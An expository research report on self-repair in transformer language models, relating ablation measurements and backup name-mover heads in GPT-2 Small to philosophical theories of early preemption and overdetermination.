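# Self-repair in language models: early preemption or overdetermination?

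## What ablation measures and what self-repair is

When researchers disable one component of a trained language model while it processes a text, later components often change their outputs in ways that partly compensate. This effect, called self-repair, happens within a single pass through the network, with no change to the weights.

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, relies heavily on ablation. A researcher switches off a component and treats the resulting damage as a measure of how much that component mattered. Self-repair complicates this measurement because, if other components compensate for the missing one, the damage is small and a component that contributed a lot to the output can look unimportant.

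### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model should continue with "Mary".

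GPT-2 Small and the other models discussed below are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the token's embedding, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, at the last word of the prompt, a head gives every earlier position a weight, collects information mainly from the positions with high weights, and adds the result to the vector at the last word. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get a long list of neuron activations, multiplies these by a second matrix, and adds the result to the vector. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

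The running vector is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components have added. An early head therefore influences a late one only through what it adds to that sum. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot react to one another, so any compensation for a missing head must come from later components.

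After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. The unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the result into a score for each token, called its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Researchers therefore usually subtract the average logit from each one, or report the difference between the logits of two candidates, such as "Mary" and "John".

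Most of these steps are additions and multiplications by fixed matrices, and this permits a useful rearrangement, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the outputs of the components at the last position (the embedding counts as one of them), let u be the unembedding vector of the token in question with the learned gain folded in, and let S be the number by which the normalization divides. Apart from a constant offset,

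logit = (c₁·u + c₂·u + … + cₙ·u) / S

The logit of "Mary" is a sum with one term for each component. Each term is that component's **direct effect**, the amount its own output adds to the token's score when every other component and the divisor S are held at their values in the intact run. The intact run, often called the "clean run" in the literature, is the model's unaltered forward pass. A direct effect can be negative, since some components lower the score of the token the model predicts.

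A researcher can compute direct effects from a single run of the intact model, but these cover only the direct path from a component to the output. A head in an early layer can have a direct effect near zero and still matter a great deal because later heads use its output. Measuring this indirect influence requires intervening on the model.

### Three ways to remove a component

Ablation replaces a component's output during a run with some other value. Three replacements are common, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set them side by side in one notation. If c(x) is the component's output on prompt x:

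- zero ablation replaces c(x) with a vector of zeros;
- mean ablation replaces it with the average of c over a reference set of prompts;
- resample ablation replaces it with c(x′), the component's output on some other prompt x′.

Zero is the simplest replacement value but the hardest to defend. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, so setting that output to zero could disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise objects that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, but it uses zero ablation in its main experiments and reruns them with mean ablation as a check.

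Mean ablation keeps whatever the reference prompts share and discards what varies between them, so what it removes depends on the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. If they had averaged over their original prompts, the mean would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which a model needs to solve the task.

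Resampling replaces a component's output with one it actually produces on another prompt. But each replacement also carries information about that other prompt, and results vary with the replacement used. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) averaged over 15 alternative prompts in *The Hydra Effect*.

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage that all these methods combine. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the particular prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which gives later components a signal that belongs to a different input or to no input. To estimate spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median component of GPT-2 Small, the damage under this best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of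 that under resampling. By their estimate, spoofing accounts for most of the damage the usual methods measure. The best constant may understate the damage somewhat, because a value tuned on prompts from a single task can retain information those prompts share, which Wang and colleagues chose their reference set to avoid. Even so, the measured effect of removing a head depends so much on the replacement that it shouldn't be treated as a single number.

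*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) pairs true statements with false ones and places every possible replacement value for an activation on a scale λ. The intact value is at +1, the midpoint between the pair is at 0, and the value from the partner prompt is at −1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, swapping in the partner's activation gives λ = −1, and using the mean over equal numbers of true and false statements gives λ = 0. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, twice as far past the midpoint as the false statement's activation. A researcher who zeroes this neuron to delete its signal has instead inserted a strong signal of the opposite kind.

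### Direct and total effect of a removal

Once a replacement is in place, there are two ways to let the rest of the model run. McGrath and colleagues write them in the notation of causal inference. Let Y be the logit of the chosen token, u the prompt, Z the component, z′ its replacement value, and M all the other components, whose intact values are m(u). Then

total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

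direct effect of the replacement = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Here "do" means that the researcher sets the variable by hand. In the formula for the total effect, every later component recomputes its output from the altered stream. In the formula for the direct effect, the researcher instead holds those outputs and the final divisor at their values from the intact run, so that only the ablated component's own term in the sum can change.

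The direct effect of an intact component is its contribution, say +0.5. The direct effect of replacing it, written ΔDE, is the change in that contribution. Under zero ablation ΔDE is exactly −0.5. Under the other two methods it is usually close to −0.5, because a head's output on unrelated text seldom favors the right token. Studies also use "direct" differently. The technique that Wang and colleagues call path patching freezes the other attention heads but lets MLP layers respond, so their "direct" effects include whatever a head does through the MLPs.

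When McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures, they expected the total effect of a removal to be at least as large as the direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to "Mary", removing it should take away that 0.5. Later components that took the head's output as input would also receive something unfamiliar, so their own contributions should shrink. If a later MLP layer had been using the head's output to add another 0.2, the total loss would be 0.7.

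The expectation assumes that later components build on what earlier ones supply, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. A later component's output is a function of the stream, and removing a vector from the stream can raise or lower that component's contribution to a given token.

### Self-repair as a difference

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap between the two effects into a definition. If Δlogit is the change in the token's logit when later components are free to respond, then

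self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. With everything else frozen, the logit would have fallen by 0.5, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Other parts of the network made up three fifths of the lost contribution.

The same head could have produced other outcomes:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Reading |
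|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | 0 | no compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | partial self-repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | complete self-repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | overcorrection |

In the first row the formula gives a negative number, which Rushing and Nanda do not call repair. Later components work worse without the head, as the naive expectation predicts. But if the head's direct effect was negative, a negative result does indicate compensation. For example, if the head had been lowering the token's logit by 0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, the formula gives −0.3 because the rest of the network has pulled the logit back toward its old value.

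Overcorrection, in the last row, means that the model favors the correct token more strongly after losing a component that supported it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the right name from the prompt in several Pythia models, which are trained on the same data at different sizes. To compare models, they interpolated to the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the gap between the right and the wrong name. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network added back about 0.55 logits, so the gap was about 0.05 wider than in the intact run.

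Gupta and colleagues also rewrite the definition as an identity in which the contribution removed, minus the harm that reaches the output, equals the sum of three changes: in the heads that had been suppressing the correct name, in all remaining heads and MLP layers, and in the final normalization. Any of these changes can be negative and add to the harm. Direct effects use the intact run's normalization divisor, but the ablated run has its own, so part of what the formula counts as self-repair can arise without any head or MLP layer having changed its output.

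The definition covers only the repair of direct effects. An early head that works entirely through later ones has no direct effect to restore. If ablating it lowers the logit by 1, the formula gives −1, which counts as breakage, even if other components compensated for part of the loss.

### Where researchers found it

Wang and colleagues first reported self-repair in 2022, in GPT-2 Small, and called the compensating heads "backup" heads. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found it in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B when they removed whole attention layers. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda reported it after removing single heads in a range of models, using ordinary text instead of a purpose-built task.

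All the quantities in these definitions are changes, so they don't show how much a component contributed before the ablation. Suppose a later head's contribution to "Mary" rises by 0.3 when a researcher removes the main head. The measured self-repair is 0.3 whether the contribution went from 0 to 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, or from −0.4 to −0.1. But in the intact run, the later head contributed nothing in the first case, already helped in the second, and worked against the answer in the third. In the third case, it still worked against the answer after the ablation, but less strongly.

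Researchers disagree about what the compensating components do before ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, write of a "dormant" backup that ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues hold that the compensating units were opposing the main component all along, and that removing it only releases the opposition. This disagreement bears on a question McGrath and colleagues had already raised, which is whether responsibility for the output lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the circuits that compensate once it is gone. They suggested that theories of actual causality, which deal with what caused a particular event, might help. Applying these theories requires knowing what the compensating parts were doing before the ablation, which the self-repair formula does not show.

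## Early preemption, overdetermination and how to tell them apart in a model

In a case of self-repair, a theory of actual causality has to explain one output of the intact run, such as GPT-2 Small ranking "Mary" first on a particular prompt.

### Why a backup defeats the simple test

Most such theories go back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 article "Causation". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives Lewis's condition for causal dependence: E depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. When both events did happen, only the second half of the condition needs testing. Ablation tests it in a network by removing C and checking whether E still occurs.

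A backup defeats this test, and philosophers usually show how with a neuron diagram, a device that Lewis made popular. Its "neurons" are idealized units that either fire or stay silent, and they have nothing to do with the neurons of a language model. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain the standard example:

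```
time 1      time 2      time 3

  C ────────▶ D ────────▶ E
  │                       ▲
  └─────────● B ──────────┘
              ▲
  A ──────────┘
```

Arrows stand for stimulation and the dot for inhibition. C and A both fire at time 1. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A would make B fire, but C inhibits B, so B does not fire. In a language model, C could be an attention head that promotes "Mary", where D is that head's contribution to the score and E is the event that "Mary" ranks first. A would be information in the prompt that a later head could use, and B would be that later head's contribution.

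If C had not fired, D would have stayed silent and nothing would have inhibited B. A would then have made B fire, and B would have made E fire. E would have fired anyway, so it does not depend on C. Yet C's signal reached E, while A's signal stopped at B. This is early preemption, in which a cause brings about the effect and also stops a backup process before it gets going.

Lewis handled such cases by counting C as a cause of E whenever a chain of dependences links the two. D depends on C. E depends on D because, if D alone had failed, C would still have silenced B and nothing would have made E fire. No such chain links A to E, since B never fired. A researcher can check the second link in a transformer by deleting the head's term from the final sum while later components still read its output from the residual stream. The score then falls by the head's direct effect, and the link holds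 if "Mary" loses first place.

### Four structures, and why a transformer has room for three

Chains of dependence do not identify the cause when the backup keeps going until the effect has happened. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's well-aimed rock passes through the place where the bottle stood. If Suzy's rock had vanished a moment before impact, Billy's would have broken the bottle. The shattering therefore does not depend on the last stage of her rock's flight, and no chain of dependence links it to her throw. Philosophers call this late preemption. Lewis returned to it in postscripts to the 1986 reprint of his article.

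Structural equations make the differences between these cases exact. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and an intervention replaces an equation with a fixed value. Below, 1 means something happens and 0 means it does not. The symbol ∧ stands for "and", ∨ for "or", and ¬ for "not".

| Structure | Equations | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | D = C; B = A ∧ ¬C; E = D ∨ B | C = A = 1, D = 1, B = 0, E = 1 |
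| Late preemption | S₁ = ST; H₂ = BT ∧ ¬S₁; S₂ = S₁ ∨ H₂ | ST = BT = 1, S₁ = 1, H₂ = 0, S₂ = 1 |
| Symmetric overdetermination | E = C ∨ A | C = A = 1, E = 1 |
| Joint causation | E = C ∧ A | C = A = 1, E = 1 |

In the second row, ST and BT are the two throws, S₁ and S₂ record whether the bottle is shattered at times 1 and 2, and H₂ records whether Billy's rock hits it. S₁, which is the effect at an earlier time, stops the backup. In the first row, C stops the backup and the effect plays no part.

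The last two rows describe a forest fire with two possible sources, a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If either alone would have burned the forest down, the fire is overdetermined. If the forest was too damp for one source to be enough, the two are joint causes.

In late preemption, the effect occurs while the backup is still under way. This can't happen in a single forward pass, because the model computes the logits once, after the last layer, and no attention head or MLP reads them. A later head may contribute less because the residual stream already favors "Mary", but then the primary's output has inhibited that head before it wrote anything, which is early preemption. If nothing inhibits the later head, its output enters the same final sum as the primary's. *What caused what?* (2017), an account of actual causation for systems such as neural networks, treats the corresponding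 case, in which two rocks arrive at the same moment, as symmetric overdetermination. Late preemption could arise when a model writes a longer text, since it reads its own earlier tokens, but self-repair studies generally score one next token.

### Halpern's definition, worked by hand

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an effect φ if three conditions hold:

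1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. There is an alternative value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that φ fails when X takes the value x′ and W stays at w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. X is minimal. If X is a group of variables, no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Lewis's simple test is the special case in which W is empty. When W is not empty, condition 2 allows the variables in W to be frozen, just as a researcher freezes a later head at its output from the intact run.

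In the early preemption diagram, we can test whether C is a cause by putting B in W, which holds B at its actual value of 0. Setting C to 0 then makes D = 0 and E = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. The effect no longer occurs, so C is a cause. Setting A to 0 leaves C = 1 and D = 1, so E = 1 whichever other variables are held fixed, and A is not a cause. C and A together are not a cause either, because C is a cause alone and condition 3 rules out larger sets that contain it. The same steps work for the rock example, where the bottle doesn't break if H₂ is held at 0 and Suzy doesn't throw.

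In symmetric overdetermination, setting C = 0 leaves A = 1 and E = 1. Freezing A at its actual value of 1 does not change E, and the same holds with A and C swapped, so neither source alone is a cause. Setting both to 0 makes E fail, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". In joint causation, setting either source to 0 makes E fail, so each is a cause by the simple test.

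The 2001 and 2005 definitions also allow the variables in W to take values they did not actually have, provided the cause is sufficient for the effect. In the forest fire, if the match is set to 0, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by symmetry so is the match. Under all three versions, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. The versions differ on overdetermination, which has two full causes under the older versions and one cause with two parts under the 2015 version. Halpern says it is arguably an advantage of the 2015 version that it separates the "either" fire from the "both" fire, which the older versions treat alike. He does not claim to have proved any version right, and says the most one can show is that a definition is useful.

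The verdict also depends on which variables the equations include. If the only variables for the rocks are the two throws and the bottle, then BS = ST ∨ BT, which has the same form as the forest fire, and the cause is the pair of throws instead of Suzy's alone. A variable for whether Billy's rock hits distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern also rewrites the forest fire with a new variable, B = ¬L ∧ MD ("the match started it and the lightning didn't"), and FF = L ∨ B. The fire still occurs in exactly the same circumstances, but the lightning is now the only cause.

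With fires and bottles, a modeler has to decide whether to include such a variable in the causal model. With a transformer there is less choice, because a researcher can measure the later head's output directly. The equations have the form of early preemption if that output is near zero in the intact run and large after the removal, and the form of overdetermination if it is large in both runs.

Freezing variables can make an event count as a cause when few people would call it one. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives either way. If the model has variables for "went left" and "went right", freezing "went left" at 0 makes the flip a cause of the arrival. The equations match those of early preemption, with the left track as the backup. Halpern answers that the frozen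 scenario, in which the switch points left but the train doesn't go left, is too abnormal to count.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as normal inside a language model, but a head's direct effect on the score helps here. A head that only controls which later head writes "Mary" resembles the switch and adds little or nothing to the score directly, whereas the primary heads in self-repair studies do add to it.

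### Contributions that are neither necessary nor sufficient

A later head can also be partly active. Dyrkolbotn (2017) discusses a parallel case in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*. One dose of a poison kills. Julie gives Bob a full dose, Jane gives him half a dose, and Bob dies. By Halpern's 2015 definition, Julie is a cause because without her dose Bob would have received only half a dose and lived. Jane is not a cause, or even part of one.

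Dyrkolbotn objects that this result is unstable. If Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, switching to it would not have saved Bob, because Jane's half would have brought the total back to one. Both would then have to change for Bob to live, so Jane becomes part of a cause, although nobody did anything different. Jane would also be part of a cause if two people had each given 99% of a dose in place of Julie.

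The same instability affects ablation. The alternatives for a head are the replacement values the researcher uses. Zero ablation corresponds to Julie giving nothing. A replacement that leaves half of the head's contribution in place corresponds to her giving half, and it can make a weakly active later head count as part of a cause when it otherwise would not. Mean ablation can have this effect when the reference prompts share information that the task needs.

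Dyrkolbotn defines the main terms so that they work with any theory of causation. An overdetermining cause is a factor that is a cause under the theory but fails the simple test. A putative cause is a factor that would pass the simple test if some of the recognized causes had taken other values and some other variables had stayed as they were. A preempted cause is a putative cause that is not a cause under the theory. Because these terms apply to single factors, the same case can contain both overdetermining and preempted causes. Under Halpern's definition, Billy's throw is preempted and Suzy's is "overdetermining", because the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. This report follows most other writers in using "overdetermination" only when both processes run to completion.

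He also proposes that a theory should count a candidate cause as a cause, not as preempted, unless the actual value of some variable that is not itself a cause shows that something blocked it. Billy's missing hit is such a value. In Jane's case, no variable shows that anything blocked her poison, so he counts her as a contributor. By this standard, a later head is a preempted backup only to the extent that its output in the intact run shows it was held back.

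### A three-way test for a model

These definitions lead to three measurements on a single prompt:

1. Run the intact model and read the later component's contribution to the score.
2. Remove the primary, let everything later recompute, and read the contribution and the score again.
3. Remove the primary again, this time with the later component frozen at its output from step 1.

McGrath and colleagues did something close to steps 1 and 2 on Chinchilla when they compared each layer's contribution before and after an ablation. Step 3 is Halpern's condition 2, with the later component as W. If the researcher freezes all later components and the normalization, the change in step 3 is the direct effect of the replacement.

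A small example with invented numbers shows what the measurements can and cannot separate. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the effect occurs when the score is above zero. The primary component contributes p. The later component contributes b in the intact run and b′ after the primary is removed. The rest of the model contributes −1 in both runs.

| Case | p | b | b′ | Intact lead | Primary removed | Primary removed, later component frozen |
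|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Partial overdetermination | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Symmetric overdetermination | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Suppressor | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Joint causation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In early preemption, the model still predicts "Mary" after the earlier component is removed, but not if the later component is also prevented from responding to the removal. In symmetric overdetermination, the model predicts "Mary" in both cases, because the later component was already contributing enough before the removal.

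With a suppressor, the later component lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact run and stops doing so when the primary is removed. The formula from the previous section gives 0.5 of self-repair here, but there was no second process for producing "Mary". In this example "Mary" loses first place when the primary is removed, so the primary is a cause by the simple test. A suppressor can also become a supporter, with b below zero and b′ above it. The rise up to zero is then released suppression, and only the part above zero comes from a backup that the primary had been holding back.

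The last two columns always differ by b′ − b, which is the self-repair in this simplified setting. It is 2 for early preemption and 0 for symmetric overdetermination. Self-repair is either support that was missing from the intact run or suppression that was present in it and then weakened. So a measurement of self-repair can't by itself be evidence of overdetermination, which has to come from b, the later component's contribution in the intact run.

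For the same reason, step 3 cannot replace step 1. Freezing the later component lowers the score further in the preemption, partial and suppressor rows. Halpern's definition also doesn't distinguish the first two rows, since in both the primary is a cause and the later component is not part of a cause. In the partial row, the later component is in Jane's position because it contributed 0.5, which was neither needed nor enough.

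Another reason Dyrkolbotn prefers the direct reading is that freezing Billy's rock so that it misses, even though Suzy never threw, creates a state that the equations rule out. A model with its primary component removed and its backup still inactive is in a similar state, which perhaps no prompt ever produces. The intact-run reading doesn't require such a state.

The test must be run on each prompt separately, because actual causation concerns individual events. An average contribution of zero could mean that a component is a silent backup on every prompt, or that it helps on half of them and suppresses the answer on the rest.

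### The verdict depends on the effect

All of these verdicts depend on the effect we choose, which in the table was that "Mary" leads. We could instead choose the exact size of the lead. In the symmetric row, removing either component lowers the lead from 3 to 1, so each would be a cause by the simple test. The two would then be joint causes instead of overdetermining the effect, even though the model is the same. In the partial row, the later component's 0.5 would also count as a cause, because the lead would have been 1 without it.

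A case of early preemption for which token ranks first is also one for the exact lead only if compensation is complete. Suppose b′ in the first row were 1.4 instead of 2. Removing the primary would lower the lead from 1 to 0.4, so the primary would be a cause of the exact lead by the simple test. The case would still be early preemption for which token ranks first, because the lead would still be positive.

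Whether a component that contributes to an outcome is a joint cause of it depends on the other components. If the outcome is the exact logit, any nonzero contribution counts, provided nothing else fully makes up for its absence. If the outcome is the ranking, a contribution counts only if the other components would not have produced the same ranking without it. When many components contribute, the question resembles a vote. Halpern discusses an example in which a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. The older definitions make each of the 17 voters a cause. Under the 2015 definition, a cause is a group just large enough to change the result, which here is eight voters, since eight switches turn 17–2 into 9–10. By that definition, if a dozen heads each add a little to "Mary", it may be that no single head is a cause of the ranking.

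Researchers should therefore state whether the effect they mean is the token ranking or the exact logit before they judge a case to be early preemption or overdetermination. The ranking determines what a user sees when a model always outputs its top token. Most self-repair studies measure the exact logit, but a change in a logit doesn't show on its own whether the top token changed.

### Positions taken so far

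In 2023, McGrath and colleagues suggested actual causality as a framework but did not apply it. In 2024, Mueller classified both the backup heads in GPT-2 Small and the Hydra effect as preemption, because each process is sufficient alone and the first, when active, triggers some mechanism that cancels the second's effect. He adds that simple ablation would find the first component but not the second. That is true only when compensation is partial, because with complete compensation, removing the first component has no net effect and the ablation misses both.

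Mueller wrote that simultaneous overdetermination had not yet been shown in large language models, even though redundancy is common in them. His explanation is that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. That agrees with the symmetric row above, where removing the primary lowers the output by two logits. He also describes how overdetermination could still arise if two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, as a logistic curve does. Either input alone brings the third neuron close to its maximum, so removing one barely changes its response. Like the ranking in the table, this saturation makes the inputs combine more like an "or" than a sum.

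Mueller anticipates the objection that these puzzles belong to all-or-nothing causation, while networks are continuous. He accepts that causes can have degrees of influence, as Lewis argued in 2000, and that this makes partial causes easier to handle. But he argues that even with graded measures, several variables that push a component toward similar values are still hard to find by altering one at a time. Researchers also usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds a chosen cutoff, which makes the result all-or-nothing again.

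The second point is right about circuits, which either include a component or leave it out. But it doesn't show that the model's output is overdetermined, because the cutoff applies to the researcher's list of components, not to the output. The selection of a top token is a better reason to think a threshold matters.

Later work has mostly kept the preemption reading. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes preemption as a case where either of two routes might have sufficed, but only one was engaged and the other was prevented from operating. It treats preemption and overdetermination as the two standard patterns for testing a method.

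Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply the idea to language models. They introduce backup heads through the story of Suzy and Billy and freeze later components, which they call witnesses. If a is the prompt, a′ an alternative prompt, M the components under test and W the witnesses, their measure of necessity is

Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

This is a graded version of Halpern's condition 2: M takes its value from the other prompt while W keeps its actual value. Since nobody knows in advance which witnesses matter, the method averages over many sets of them. In GPT-2 Small, the backup heads rank above the primary heads without witnesses and below them with witnesses. Early preemption predicts this reversal, but partial overdetermination and released suppression could also produce it, so it doesn't establish what the backup heads were doing in the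 intact run.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, including Mueller (2026), measure how far the effect of removing two groups together differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the example above, this quantity also equals b′ − b, so it is positive both for a preempted backup and for a suppressor that eases off. They also measure each head's effect while the rest of the model is intact, which is needed to separate the two cases. Three of the four backups that most resemble the primaries have about the same effect whether or not the primaries are present, and another backup switches from hurting the right answer to helping it once the primaries are removed. They expect both preemption and overdetermination to be frequent because networks contain so much redundancy, but for overdetermination this is still a prediction, without a demonstrated case.

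## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small

Few studies have measured what backup components contribute both before and after an ablation. The fullest measurements are of GPT-2 Small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. The correct continuation is the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, which here is Mary, the indirect object, who receives the drink.

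### How the model arrives at "Mary"

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of them.

A model can solve the task in three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced a similar procedure to 26 attention heads. Researchers label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, and the last layer is 11.

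The process starts at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads at that position attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. Previous-token heads mark the word after the first "John" as following a "John", and the induction heads attend to that word. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) then move this information to the final word, "to". There it changes the queries (the vectors that determine which earlier words a head attends to) of later heads, so that they attend less to "John".

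Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name movers. At the final word they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and write a vector that raises its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's weights. The original name was among the five tokens the output most favored in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers.

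### The eight backups

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, by mean ablation over prompts with three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, far less than it should have if the name movers did all the copying. With the name movers still ablated, they searched again for heads that directly affect the margin and found that other heads had become the main contributors.

They kept eight of the heads that now raised the margin, all with no other role in the circuit and an effect above 2%. They call the choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

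The paper gives two accounts of what these heads do in the intact run. According to the introduction, they copy the name "but only when regular Name-Mover Heads are ablated", which would be a clean case of early preemption. According to an appendix, the heads that contributed most after the knockout already had a slightly positive effect before it, which would be partial overdetermination. Mueller classifies the backups as preempted and Gong and colleagues call them "dormant", which agrees with the introduction.

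### Which name movers a backup can respond to

The layer numbers alone are enough to settle part of the question. A head reads only what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so a name mover can't have suppressed a head in its own layer or an earlier one. The table compares the eight backups with the three name movers and gives Wang and colleagues' description of how each backup behaved before the knockout.

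| Backup | Name movers in earlier layers | Behavior before the knockout |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | none | attends to "Mary" and copies it |
| 9.7 | none | attends to the second "John" and writes negatively |
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.6, 9.9 | attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| 10.2 | 9.6, 9.9 | attends equally to both names and copies both |
| 11.2 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attends more to the first "John" and favors "John" |
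| 11.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attends equally to both names and copies both |

None of the three name movers can preempt heads 9.0 and 9.7, which run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0. Removing the name movers therefore does not change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. Their measured effect on the margin can still change a little, because the final normalization changes and because path patching lets later MLP layers respond. They are listed as backups because Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, and a head can meet that criterion without having changed. Head 9.0 looks like a weaker name mover that was already working alongside the others before the knockout.

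Head 10.0 can't have preempted any of the four backups in layer 10, but heads 9.6 and 9.9 could have. Only the two backups in layer 11 could have responded to all three name movers. The architecture rules out ten of the 24 pairings of a name mover with a backup.

Head 10.0 can itself respond to 9.6 and 9.9. Wang and colleagues note that the later heads in these classes depend on the earlier ones, so the distinction between name movers and backups depends partly on which heads contributed most in the intact run.

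The descriptions also make it doubtful that one verdict fits all eight heads. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 each copy both names, so each head's two contributions largely cancel in the margin. They would look dormant if only the margin were measured, although they were active. Head 11.2 favored "John" before the knockout, but the list contains only heads that helped "Mary" after it, so this head seems to have worked against "Mary" in the intact run and supported it in the ablated one.

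### What happens when the name movers go

Gong and colleagues measured the hand-off in 2026 using conditional co-ablation, which removes a candidate head with and without the name movers in place. They used one sentence template, 96 prompts for each of four random seeds, and zero ablation. They computed every head's direct contribution to the margin at the last word, first in the intact run and then with heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 set to zero. The second-to-last row below is the margin minus the heads' contributions, and comes mainly from MLP layers and embeddings.

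| Source | Intact run | Name movers zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| **Margin** | **2.57** | **2.29** | **−0.28** |

The name-mover heads supplied 2.52 logits of the 2.57-logit margin, but removing them reduced the margin by only 0.28. By the formula for self-repair, the rest of the network made up about 2.24 logits, or 89% of the name movers' contribution.

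The backups account for half of that repair. The other half came from the remaining 133 heads, whose combined effect on "Mary" was negative in the intact run and slightly positive after the knockout. This group includes the negative name movers, and Wang and colleagues had already seen the effect of one of them, 10.7, turn positive. Much of the second half therefore comes from reduced suppression, which is neither preemption nor overdetermination. Because the figure is a sum over 133 heads, it doesn't show how much of the rise came from heads that stopped suppressing "Mary" and how much from heads that began to promote it.

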